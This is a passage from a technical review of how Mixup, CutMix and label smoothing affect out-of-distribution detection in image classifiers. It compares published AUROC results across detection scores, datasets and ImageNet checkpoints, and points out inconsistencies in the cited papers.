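Noise is an unstable test. With plain training, AUROC on uniform noise was 89.2%, yet the detector caught none of the noise at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Both can be true only if most of the noise images had similar scores, a little above the lowest 5% of ID scores. This is plausible because a network probably responds similarly to different images of random noise. AUROC then behaves almost as if the test set contained a single image, so it can move towards 0% or 100% depending on the score that image happens to get after training.

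This instability may also explain the jump from 73% to 96% that Thulasidasan and colleagues measured on Gaussian noise. It could affect the averages in the *PixMix* paper too, because three of its seven OOD sets are synthetic. Pinto and colleagues used only real images, so the problem does not affect their results.

With the two noise sets left out and only photographs remaining, Mixup still lowers the average in the CutMix paper from 86.2% to 64.1%, a loss of 22 points. Cutout loses only 2 points on the same photographs but does almost as badly as Mixup on Gaussian noise. Cutout never softens a label, so soft labels can't be the only cause of the collapse on noise. They could still be a cause of the loss on photographs.

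Mixup's effect also depends on how the photographs are prepared. It makes detection 10 points worse on cropped LSUN images and 27 points worse on resized ones, although both come from the same collection. Resizing changes fine detail but leaves the subject recognisable, so some of the Mixup network's errors probably have to do with image texture and sharpness rather than unfamiliar objects.

Yun and colleagues conclude that Mixup makes networks more overconfident on OOD images, the opposite of what Thulasidasan and colleagues observed on STL-10. The drop in AUROC that Yun and colleagues report does not establish greater overconfidence, since lower confidence on ID images could also cause it.

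Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 workshop paper by Chun and others as earlier evidence that such augmentations weaken detection. The same six people wrote both the workshop paper and the CutMix paper, so the workshop paper is not independent support.

### CutMix against plain training

CutMix gained an average of 7.1 points in the paper that introduced it, but other teams did not find a gain that large. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised AUROC by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on ImageNet. Pinto and colleagues found that it beat plain training in six comparisons and lost in six, for an average loss of half a point. Their results ranged from a gain of 5.5 points to a loss of 10.2, both on SVHN, so the choice of network and training set mattered more than CutMix did.

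These papers agree more on how CutMix compares with Mixup. CutMix had the higher AUROC on all seven OOD sets in its own paper, in all three averages in the *PixMix* paper and in 11 of the 12 CIFAR comparisons by Pinto and colleagues. Both methods blend labels the same way, so the difference must come from the images or the mixing strength. One plausible reason is that every region of a CutMix image is a piece of an ordinary photograph, whereas Mixup trains the network on transparent overlays that resemble neither ID nor OOD photographs.

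Even this ordering does not always hold, since CutMix did more harm than Mixup in the ImageNet-200 experiment by Xiong and colleagues. But that experiment also used stronger mixing for CutMix, so the extra harm could be due to the method, the value of α, or both.

Pinto and colleagues also trained networks that switched at random between Mixup and CutMix, a common recipe for vision transformers. This combination beat plain training in 9 of 12 comparisons, which is surprising given how Mixup did alone. But most of the gains were below 2 points, and in one of the three comparisons it lost, the AUROC on SVHN of the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 dropped from 96.00% to 83.46%.

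### Blending features instead of pixels

The most favourable results for mixing come from a method that blends features. Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2022), in *Teach me how to Interpolate a Myriad of Embeddings*, introduced MultiMix, which works on the feature vectors that enter the network's final layer (also called embeddings). For a batch of 128 images with features z₁, …, z₁₂₈ and labels y₁, …, y₁₂₈, it forms

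z̃ = Σ λₖzₖ

ỹ = Σ λₖyₖ

where the 128 weights λₖ add up to 1 and come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two weights. MultiMix makes 1,000 such blends per batch. This costs little because only the final layer has to process them.

MultiMix's labels are much softer than Mixup's, which never cover more than two classes. If the Dirichlet parameter is 1, the largest of the 128 weights averages about 4%, and a random batch from CIFAR-100 contains about 72 of the 100 classes. The network therefore learns to spread its prediction over dozens of classes for features near the middle of the batch. If OOD images tend to have features near that middle, MultiMix's predictions should have noticeably higher entropy for them than for ID images.

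*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the work, reported detection results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The Dense MultiMix variant blends the features at each position in the image separately. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the AUROC that Yun and colleagues obtained with plain training on the same pairs of datasets.

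| OOD images | Plain | Mixup | CutMix | MultiMix | Dense MultiMix | Plain, Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 47.1 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| iSUN | 72.3 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 64.8 | 62.8 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 88.9 |

MultiMix beats plain training by 13 to 36 points, but the baseline is very weak. On LSUN the baseline does worse than chance, while the plain network of Yun and colleagues reached 86.5%. That network was larger and more accurate, which may explain part of the 39-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. MultiMix scores below this stronger baseline on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet and matches it on iSUN.

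Most of the comparison values, including those for plain training, Mixup and CutMix, come from an earlier paper by the same four researchers, so any problem with the baseline in that paper would carry over. Venkataramanan and colleagues also applied MultiMix to only about half of the batches and pixel-level Mixup to the others. The advantage of more than 20 points over Mixup alone suggests that blending features helps, but the size of the gain over plain training is uncertain.

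### Which differences could explain the opposite results

Mixing strength does not explain why Thulasidasan and colleagues disagree with Pinto and colleagues, because the mixing was nearly the same in both studies and, if anything, weaker where it did harm. The dominant image has an average weight of 0.84 at α = 0.4, which gave the gain on STL-10, and 0.87 at α = 0.3, which gave the losses on CIFAR.

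Differences in detection scores may explain a little of the disagreement. Thulasidasan and colleagues used softmax confidence for both networks, whereas Pinto and colleagues evaluated the plain network with whichever score suited it best. A better score for the plain STL-10 network might have reduced Mixup's 2.7-point lead. But Yun and colleagues also used softmax confidence throughout and found the largest losses.

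Another possible cause is the source of the OOD images. STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, so the ID and OOD images in the STL-10 test shared a source, and the detector could not rely on differences in image quality. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also share a source, a collection of small web images, and Mixup lowered detection scores by 4 to 5 points there for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

A weak baseline leaves room for Mixup to improve detection but does not make a gain likely. Mixup's two largest gains, on Gaussian noise after STL-10 training and on LSUN in the MultiMix comparison, both occurred where plain training did poorly. But Mixup also lost 9 points on iSUN from a baseline of 72.3%, and 6 points from a baseline of 77.7% in the CIFAR-100 average of Hendrycks and colleagues.

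That leaves the small size of STL-10 and the VGG-16 architecture as the main untested explanations. Training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 with and without Mixup would be a simple test of dataset size.

The losses themselves also vary enormously. Three of the teams trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on Tiny ImageNet, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

| Study and network | α | Plain | Mixup | Change |
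|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 79.89 | 80.14 | +0.25 |
| Pinto and colleagues, WideResNet28-10 | 0.3 | 80.99 | 80.61 | −0.38 |
| Venkataramanan and colleagues, ResNet-18 | – | 64.8 | 62.8 | −2.0 |
| Yun and colleagues, PyramidNet-200, cropped images | 0.5 or 1 | 88.9 | 71.6 | −17.3 |
| Yun and colleagues, PyramidNet-200, resized images | 0.5 or 1 | 84.2 | 56.8 | −27.4 |

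Yun and colleagues mixed more strongly than Pinto and colleagues, which might explain their larger losses. Their network, training schedule and image preparation also differed, and any of these could have contributed. They also used MSP for Mixup where Pinto and colleagues used entropy, but both scores come from the same softmax probabilities, so the choice of score is unlikely to produce a gap of 17 points or more. Telling these causes apart requires changing α and the score one at a time on a fixed network, as ablations published in 2025 did.

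## Controlled tests of mixing strength and detection score

The early comparisons differed in network, mixing strength, detection score and test images all at once. Three later sets of experiments hold most of these fixed. In the largest, Xiong and colleagues investigated why newer ImageNet models in the torchvision library classify better than older ones but detect OOD images worse. The newer training recipe adds several components to the older one, so they trained networks from scratch with one component added at a time.

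The experiments used ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Each result is the mean of three random seeds on OpenOOD's test sets. The spread between seeds isn't reported, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

In the main paper, "mixup" means Mixup at α = 0.2 and CutMix at α = 1 used together. Only the supplement by Xiong and colleagues separates the two, and only for ImageNet-200. The figures for the plain baseline come from OpenOOD's own checkpoints. When Xiong and colleagues retrained the plain network on ImageNet-200, they got an average AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 87.0% for the checkpoints.

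### Stronger mixing, worse detection

The supplement varies α for each method on ImageNet-200, with the maximum logit as the detection score. The reported AUROC is the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD results.

| Training | α | Average weight of the larger label | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 1.00 | 87.01 | 86.37 |
| Mixup | 0.2 | 0.90 | 86.48 | 87.11 |
| Mixup | 1 | 0.75 | 84.70 | 86.27 |
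| Mixup | 10 | 0.59 | 81.82 | 82.04 |
| CutMix | 0.2 | 0.90 | 83.93 | 86.68 |
| CutMix | 1 | 0.75 | 82.45 | 86.30 |
| CutMix | 10 | 0.59 | 81.58 | 85.89 |

Weak Mixup barely harms detection here. At α = 0.2, AUROC falls by half a point relative to the OpenOOD checkpoints and by less than 0.2 points relative to the retrained baseline, while accuracy rises by 0.7 points. At α = 1, AUROC falls by 2.3 points. Accuracy is almost the same as after plain training, so worse classification can't explain that drop. It could explain the drop at α = 10, where accuracy falls by more than four points.

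CutMix follows a different curve. It already loses 3.1 points at α = 0.2, and only another 2.3 when α is raised to 10.

The combined experiment left open whether CutMix did more harm than Mixup only because its α was larger. The controlled tests show that the larger α was only part of the reason. The two settings that Xiong and colleagues combined, Mixup at α = 0.2 and CutMix at α = 1, differ by 4.0 points. Switching from Mixup to CutMix at α = 0.2 accounts for 2.6 points, and raising CutMix's α to 1 accounts for 1.5 (the parts don't sum to 4.0 because of rounding).

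At equal α, Mixup and CutMix draw their label weights from the same distribution, so the difference in detection must come from the images. CutMix images look mostly like ordinary photographs, so low confidence on them may carry over to clean ID images more easily than low confidence on Mixup overlays. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it conflicts with the early papers, in which CutMix nearly always gave better OOD detection than Mixup.

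The supplement also varies the strength of label smoothing. AUROC falls from 87.0% to 84.0% at the usual share of β = 0.1, then rises slightly to 84.7% at β = 0.5. It drops to 81.3% only at β = 0.95, where accuracy falls sharply to 75.3%. The figures are nearly flat over the practical range, although Xiong and colleagues describe a steady decline with larger β. AUROC changes clearly with strength only for Mixup and CutMix.

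The α sweep covers one dataset, one network and one score, so it doesn't show that α = 0.2 is safe elsewhere. Pinto and colleagues measured an average drop of 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, which is a reason to doubt that it is.

### Soft labels or altered images

Mixup changes the images and the labels together. The other parts of the torchvision recipe change only one of them, or neither, so comparing them with Mixup gives some idea of where the harm comes from. Random Erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one random transformation, such as a change of brightness. The table gives the averages of near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200.

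| Added to plain training | Softens labels | Maximum logit | KNN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| Random Erasing | No | 86.8 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| TrivialAugment | No | 86.8 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| 200 epochs instead of 100 | No | 87.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| Running average of the weights | No | 87.8 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | Yes | 84.0 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
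| Mixup, α = 0.2 | Yes | 86.5 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| CutMix, α = 1 | Yes | 82.5 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Mixup and CutMix | Yes | 85.1 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix | Yes | 83.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 |

With the maximum logit score, methods that leave the labels unchanged stay within a point of plain training. Methods that soften the labels lose up to 4.6 points, except for weak Mixup. Label smoothing does not change the images, so soft labels alone are enough to worsen detection with this score. The contrast is larger in FPR95, which rises on far-OOD images from 34% to 36% with weak Mixup, but to 48% with label smoothing and 54% with CutMix.

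The KNN column has no such split. Random Erasing and TrivialAugment lower KNN's AUROC by about 0.8 points, more than label smoothing or weak Mixup does. Xiong and colleagues say the effect on KNN is one point or less, but CutMix alone lowers AUROC by 1.4 points.

The main paper's Mixup figure for ImageNet-200 is wrong because of a labelling error. A table lists an AUROC of 84.00%, an FPR95 of 57.81% and an accuracy of 86.87% for Mixup, but these are exactly the label-smoothing results from the supplement, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD. A supplementary table on repairs to Mixup repeats the error. Elsewhere, the supplement twice gives AUROC results for Mixup and CutMix together that average 85.09%, so the combination lowers AUROC by 1.9 points, not 3.0.

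### Better features, worse logits

On the CIFAR datasets, whether mixing appears to harm OOD detection depends on the detection score. In the next table, "mixing" means Mixup and CutMix together, and the values are AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Training set | Added to plain training | Maximum logit, near / far | KNN, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 87.52 / 91.10 | 90.64 / 92.96 |
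| | Label smoothing | 82.13 / 86.05 | 90.03 / 93.12 |
| | Mixing | 84.39 / 88.89 | 91.58 / 94.33 |
| | TrivialAugment | 92.15 / 95.28 | 92.32 / 95.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nothing | 81.05 / 79.67 | 80.18 / 82.40 |
| | Label smoothing | 80.35 / 78.44 | 78.84 / 81.24 |
| | Mixing | 77.57 / 72.68 | 78.99 / 83.08 |
| | TrivialAugment | 81.92 / 82.91 | 79.98 / 85.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | Nothing | 82.90 / 91.11 | 81.59 / 91.49 |
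| | Mixing | 81.48 / 88.70 | 80.98 / 90.17 |

On CIFAR-10, mixing lowers the maximum logit's AUROC by 3.1 points on near-OOD data and 2.2 on far-OOD data, but in the same networks it raises KNN's AUROC by 0.9 and 1.4 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit's AUROC falls by 3.5 points on near-OOD data and 7.0 on far-OOD data, while KNN's falls by 1.2 on near-OOD data and rises by 0.7 on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-200, KNN's AUROC falls slightly on both.

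The gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the altered images. TrivialAugment, which alters only the images, improves KNN by more than mixing does, and Random Erasing improves it by 0.7 and 1.0 points. Label smoothing, which alters only the labels, barely changes it. So mixing the images may help the network learn better features, while mixing the labels may degrade the logits the final layer computes from them.

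A comparison with all four augmentations at once fits this reading. On CIFAR-10, adding Random Erasing, label smoothing and mixing to training with TrivialAugment improves KNN detection by another 0.5 points on near-OOD data and 1.1 on far-OOD data, but worsens maximum-logit detection by 6.3 and 3.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the same additions worsen maximum-logit detection by 3.6 and 8.1 points and KNN detection by less than half a point. This contrast between logits and features also led Xiong and colleagues to try AugDelete, a repair that retrains only the final layer.

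A second case of swapped rows affects CIFAR-10. The supplement's table of augmentations assigns the maximum logit values as shown above, but its table on AugDelete swaps the mixing and label-smoothing rows. A third table, on repairs to Mixup, matches the first, so the assignment above is probably right. Detection with the maximum logit score gets worse under either assignment. The KNN gain is less certain, because it would belong to label smoothing if the first table were wrong.

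### Six scores on the same ImageNet-200 networks

The supplement adds several more scores for ImageNet-200. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features usually vary. GEN computes a generalised entropy from the softmax probabilities.

| Score | What it uses | Plain | Label smoothing | Mixing | Change with mixing |
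|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGuide | Features and logits | 87.83 | 71.48 | 78.43 | −9.4 |
| Energy | Logits | 86.68 | 82.15 | 84.06 | −2.6 |
| ViM | Features and logits | 86.98 | 83.31 | 84.52 | −2.5 |
| Maximum logit | Logits | 87.01 | 84.00 | 85.09 | −1.9 |
| GEN | Softmax probabilities | 87.49 | 85.41 | 86.09 | −1.4 |
| KNN | Features | 86.54 | 86.26 | 85.58 | −1.0 |

After plain training, all six detection scores perform within 1.3 points of each other and NNGuide is the best, but after training with mixing, NNGuide is the worst by more than five points. Someone whose network was trained with mixing can therefore choose a poor detection score by relying on a benchmark of plain networks.

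The larger loss for energy than for the maximum logit has a likely explanation in the identity that links them to MSP. Rearranged, it reads

energy score = maximum logit − log MSP

The last term raises the score more when the model is less sure. It adds 0.01 for an input with an MSP of 0.99 and 1.2 for one with an MSP of 0.3. Since the model is more often unsure about OOD inputs, the term moves their scores towards those of ID inputs. It has little effect after plain training, when the logits are large, but a larger effect after training with soft labels, which shrink the logits and spread the probabilities.

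NNGuide uses energy twice, because it also weights each neighbouring training image by that image's own energy score. This may partly explain its 9.4-point loss. But energy loses only 2.6 points and KNN 1.0, which would suggest a much smaller loss for NNGuide, and Xiong and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Softmax confidence on CIFAR-100

These experiments do not cover mixing's effect on MSP, the score that several of the early papers used. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report it in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They mainly propose a way to evaluate OOD detection together with the detection of a classifier's own errors, but they also introduce a training method, SURE+, and compare it with Mixup, CutMix and other methods. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times with each method, using the same optimiser settings. They also fine-tuned a large vision transformer,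 DINOv3 ViT-L/16, on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for near-OOD and far-OOD.

| Network | Plain | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 / 79.31 | 80.54 / 79.25 | 77.66 / 76.49 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1K | 81.69 / 90.63 | 80.54 / 89.44 | 80.33 / 89.07 |

On CIFAR-100, Mixup makes almost no difference to MSP. The far-OOD change is 0.06 points, much smaller than the standard deviation of about one point between plain runs. CutMix lowers performance by around three points, and its results vary more from run to run, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.9 points. CutMix also did more harm than Mixup in the α sweep.

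This result is surprising given the 22-point loss on photographs that Yun and colleagues reported for Mixup. They also trained on CIFAR-100 and scored with MSP, so neither the training set nor the score alone can explain that loss. Mixing strength might explain it, because Li and colleagues don't state the α they used for Mixup, but in the ImageNet-200 sweep even α = 10 caused a loss of only about five points.

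The transformer loses 1.2 points on both kinds of OOD image with Mixup and slightly more with CutMix. Based on the description, these drops appear to come from single runs, but they are still notable because fine-tuning lasted only 20 epochs at a very low learning rate and the network had already learned its features without any mixing. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points in the same runs.

Li and colleagues also tested each network in a system that has to reject both OOD inputs and inputs it would misclassify. The system accepts an input only if it passes two thresholds, one on MSP and one on a second score. They plot the fraction of all accepted inputs that are OOD or misclassified against the share of ID images accepted, and measure the area under the curve, where lower is better. The areas below are for CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images and are multiplied by 1,000.

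| Second score | Plain | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP only) | 367.6 | 357.5 | 427.0 |
| KNN | 334.7 | 319.3 | 312.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 355.1 | 345.9 | 374.3 |
| OpenMax | 365.9 | 308.2 | 350.2 |
| ViM | 321.1 | 346.4 | 402.1 |
| ReAct | 331.4 | 352.7 | 417.2 |

The measure depends on accuracy as well as detection, and the Mixup network was 1.2 points more accurate than the plain one. The fairest comparison is therefore how much adding a second score to MSP improves the result within each training method's column. Adding KNN reduces the area by 33 after plain training, 38 after Mixup and 115 after CutMix. Adding ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, reduces it by 36 after plain training but only 5 after Mixup and 10 after CutMix. ViM shows the same pattern as ReAct.

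OpenMax gains the most from Mixup. It compares an image's outputs with the average outputs for each class, so it relies on distances, as KNN and Mahalanobis do. CutMix with KNN does better than every plain-training system in the table, although CutMix's MSP is the worst of the three. On near-OOD images the second score matters much less, and CutMix is worse than plain training with every score Li and colleagues tried.

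Picking a single score and test set can make either side look right. For example, Li and colleagues themselves report that CutMix improved a CIFAR-100 network's detection of MNIST digits when the score was KL matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with typical probabilities for each class.

### Larger losses on CIFAR-10

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the widest spread between scores in an appendix to *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without Mixup and tested a range of detectors on OpenOOD's six OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The table gives average AUROC over the six sets.

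| Score | Plain | Mixup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.05 | 84.44 | −3.6 |
| ODIN | 87.30 | 66.35 | −21.0 |
| Energy | 88.74 | 73.40 | −15.3 |
| NCI | 90.49 | 82.04 | −8.5 |
| ViM | 88.41 | 88.67 | +0.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.55 | 91.31 | +1.8 |
| KNN | 91.26 | 93.80 | +2.5 |

The printed averages for KNN don't match the results for the six datasets, which average 91.1% and 92.8%, so KNN's gain is closer to 1.7 points. This agrees with the KNN gain that Xiong and colleagues found on the same training set with the same type of network.

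Energy's AUROC drops four times as much as MSP's, which suggests that Mixup disrupts the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect MSP. The largest drop is on SVHN, where energy's AUROC falls from 85.4% to 55.4%, close to chance.

ODIN's loss looks surprising for a score that, like MSP, takes the largest softmax probability. But ODIN first divides the logits by a temperature, usually a very large one, and also adjusts the image slightly to raise the network's confidence. At a large temperature the largest probability is approximately

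(1/C) · [1 + (maximum logit − average logit)/T]

where C is the number of classes and T the temperature. ODIN then ranks images almost entirely by how far the top logit stands above the average one. Shrunken logits on ID images hurt such a score directly, whereas MSP levels off near 1 and is less sensitive to their size.

Scores that use the final layer mostly get worse, while those that don't, such as KNN and Mahalanobis, improve. NCI, which is partly feature-based but compares features with the final layer's weights, loses 8.5 points. An ensemble of five networks is an exception, since it relies on the networks' predictions but still gains one point.

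Choi and colleagues also report that AUROC fell from 76.3% to 20.5% for fDBD, a score that measures distance to the boundaries between classes. An AUROC that low means the score usually ranks in-distribution and OOD inputs in the wrong order. On three of the four far-OOD sets, fDBD was already close to failing after plain training, at 57% to 66%, so something other than Mixup may be wrong there.

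Choi and colleagues had a stake in the outcome because they were also testing their own detector, Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping. It treats the network's output as a length and a direction, and they argue that this structure lets it benefit from Mixup where conventional methods do not. They report a gain of 6.4 points in the text, but their tables show a rise from 85.0% to 90.3%, or 5.3 points. The detector's score without Mixup was lower than every score in the table above, and even with Mixup it does slightly worse than KNN without Mixup. KNN and Mahalanobis also improved with Mixup, which weakens the argument that only Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping benefits from it.

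The main weakness of this comparison is that Choi and colleagues don't say how strongly they mixed the images for the conventional scores. Their description of the training could mean either ordinary pairs or blends of 20 images. Blends of 20 would give much softer labels than any setting Xiong and colleagues tried. That might explain why the energy score lost 15 points here, when the maximum logit lost only two to three on CIFAR-10 in the earlier experiments.

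## Released ImageNet models trained with Mixup or CutMix

Most people who need an ImageNet classifier download a trained network, called a checkpoint, instead of training one. Checkpoints come from many teams and differ in much more than their use of mixing, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about Mixup than a controlled experiment. But the comparison shows how well detection works on the networks people use, which have 1,000 classes and training runs several times longer than in most of the controlled tests.

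### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports the largest such comparison, testing 21 detection scores on 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints. It adapts a collection of 48 ImageNet networks from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), which studied whether a network's reliance on texture or shape predicts its robustness. All 56 checkpoints share one architecture and one training set, so differences in detection come from how each was trained.

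The OOD images come from eight datasets in four groups. Two groups are OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues added an "extreme" group and a synthetic group. The extreme group contains MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothes, and the synthetic group imitates faults such as a broken sensor. The table gives averages over all scores and datasets.

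| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe (baseline) | 76.19 | 3.62 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 1.49 | 88.07 | 44.60 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| Second torchvision recipe | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

Mixup, CutMix and the second torchvision recipe, which uses both, improve accuracy, but their AUROCs are 5, 9 and 15 points below the baseline, respectively. Only one of the 56 networks detects OOD images worse than the second torchvision recipe, and that network's accuracy is only 54.6%.

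AugMix has the highest AUROC. It blends several altered copies of an image with the original and keeps the original label. Its accuracy is within 0.1 points of Mixup's, so accuracy can't explain the 5.6-point gap in AUROC. This agrees with the controlled tests, in which augmentations that left the labels unchanged did little harm.

PixMix, another method that keeps one-hot labels, is a point below the baseline. In its own paper, it raised AUROC on ImageNet by 6 points, but with different test images and a different choice of scores. Networks trained without mixing can also have low AUROC. One trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together, averages 79.0%, slightly less than CutMix.

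Krumpl and colleagues report that, across the whole collection, detection improves with accuracy up to the baseline's 76% and then declines. The correlation above 76% is very weak (−0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1), and several of the most accurate networks use mixing, so the decline is poor evidence that accuracy itself harms detection.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested correctly classified and misclassified ImageNet photographs separately. For a typical network, the detectors did about 10 points better at telling OOD images from correctly classified photographs than from misclassified ones. For the Mixup and CutMix networks, this gap almost disappeared. That would fit Xia and colleagues' explanation for label smoothing, in which the scores of the best-supported predictions fall most. The result is strange for MSP, though, because it suggests that the top probability hardly differs between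 right and wrong answers. Krumpl and colleagues do not explain it.

### How the features change

The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares the features of four of these networks on ImageNet test images. Total variance measures how widely the feature vectors scatter, and the norm is the length of a feature vector. Effective dimension is the participation ratio,

(Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ²

where eᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If k directions share the variance equally, it equals k. Sparsity is the share of activations below 0.001. The table gives each value as a multiple of the baseline's.

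| Measure | Mixup | CutMix | Second torchvision recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average norm | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of the norm | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Effective dimension | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| Sparsity | about 1 | about 7 | about 100 |

Krumpl and colleagues describe the features as progressively more compressed from Mixup to CutMix to the second recipe. Variance and norm fit that description, but effective dimension does not, because it drops with Mixup and CutMix and then doubles with the second recipe.

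Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so shorter feature vectors tend to give smaller logits. The standard deviation of the norm shrinks less than the average, and under Mixup it grows. The ratio of standard deviation to average is 1.5 times the baseline's with Mixup, 1.7 times with CutMix and 2.2 times with the second recipe. If every vector shrank by the same factor, the ranking by maximum logit would hardly change. Instead, some ID images have much shorter vectors than others, which may lower their maximum logits into the range of OOD images. The measurements include no OOD images, so they can't show whether OOD features shrink less.

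The scores do overlap more. The next table gives FPR95 with iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as the OOD set. Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD's code, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Score | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | Second torchvision recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| ReAct | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |

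ReAct makes about half as many false alarms as the maximum logit on the baseline network. But on the network trained with the second recipe, it flags 89% of ordinary ImageNet photographs as out-of-distribution, close to the 95% that random scores would give.

ReAct depends on a pattern that plain training produces. For ID images, the average activation is nearly the same in every unit of the last hidden layer. For OOD images, activations are lower on average but vary much more from unit to unit, with some high peaks. Capping the activations removes those peaks, which would otherwise give an OOD image a high energy score, and lowers the activations of ID images less. In networks trained with mixing, this pattern gradually changes and the cap loses its advantage.

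One possible reason is sparse activations. If most activations are near zero, the few large ones probably hold much of the information about the class, and the cap removes part of it from ID images too. A badly chosen cap is not the reason, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned such settings on a validation set with both ID and OOD images.

KNN and GRAM depend less on the size of the activations. The usual version of KNN scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances, so a general fall in norms doesn't affect it. GRAM multiplies pairs of feature channels in many layers and flags an image if the products fall outside the range found on training images. That range comes from the same network, so it adjusts to smaller activations. GRAM also uses earlier layers, which contain information that the last layer may have lost. Across all 56 networks, GRAM's AUROC was on average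 only 1.7 points lower than on the baseline.

### The two torchvision recipes

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two checkpoints for several architectures, an older one trained with a simple recipe and a newer, more accurate one. Comparing the two led Xiong and colleagues to run their controlled tests. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD. ASH, like ReAct, modifies the activations before computing the logits.

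| Score | First recipe | Second recipe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | −0.7 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | −0.9 |
| MSP | 80.63 | 77.01 | −3.6 |
| Maximum logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | −10.2 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | −20.9 |
| ViM | 82.38 | 57.01 | −25.4 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | −29.8 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | −30.4 |

Energy and ASH drop almost to chance, while KNN and GEN lose less than a point. The network trained with the second recipe has the same accuracy (80.92%) as the one Krumpl and colleagues tested and is almost certainly the same checkpoint. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence about it.

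GEN is a generalised entropy over the M largest class probabilities, with its sign reversed so that ID images score higher:

GEN = −Σ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and a common choice on ImageNet is γ = 0.1 with M = 100. With an exponent this small, even unlikely classes add substantially to the sum. A class with probability 0.9 adds 0.79, one with probability 0.001 adds 0.50, and one with probability 0.000001 adds 0.25.

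GEN can therefore separate images that MSP cannot. Suppose two images have a top probability of 0.6. In the first, a single other class has almost all of the remaining 0.4, and 98 more classes have one in a million each. In the second, 99 classes share the 0.4 equally. MSP is 0.6 for both, but GEN's sum is 26 for the first image and 58 for the second, so GEN ranks the second as more likely to be OOD. Soft labels lower the top probability on ID images, but a network can still spread its remaining probability over more classes for OOD images than for ID ones. This is probably why GEN loses less than MSP.

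On the second-recipe ResNet-50, the energy score reaches 52.9% and MSP reaches 77.0%. The maximum logit, which is the sum of the energy score and log MSP, falls between them at 72.8%. Nearly all the useful information is in the probabilities, and the overall level of the logits mostly adds noise.

Having 1,000 classes may make this worse, because the energy score then includes 999 logits besides the largest. In the made-up example below, those 999 logits are all 0 for the ID image and all 1.5 for the OOD image.

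| | Top logit, ID / OOD | Energy, ID / OOD | MSP, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large logits | 16 / 10 | 16.0 / 10.2 | 1.00 / 0.83 |
| Halved top logits | 8 / 5 | 8.3 / 8.4 | 0.75 / 0.03 |

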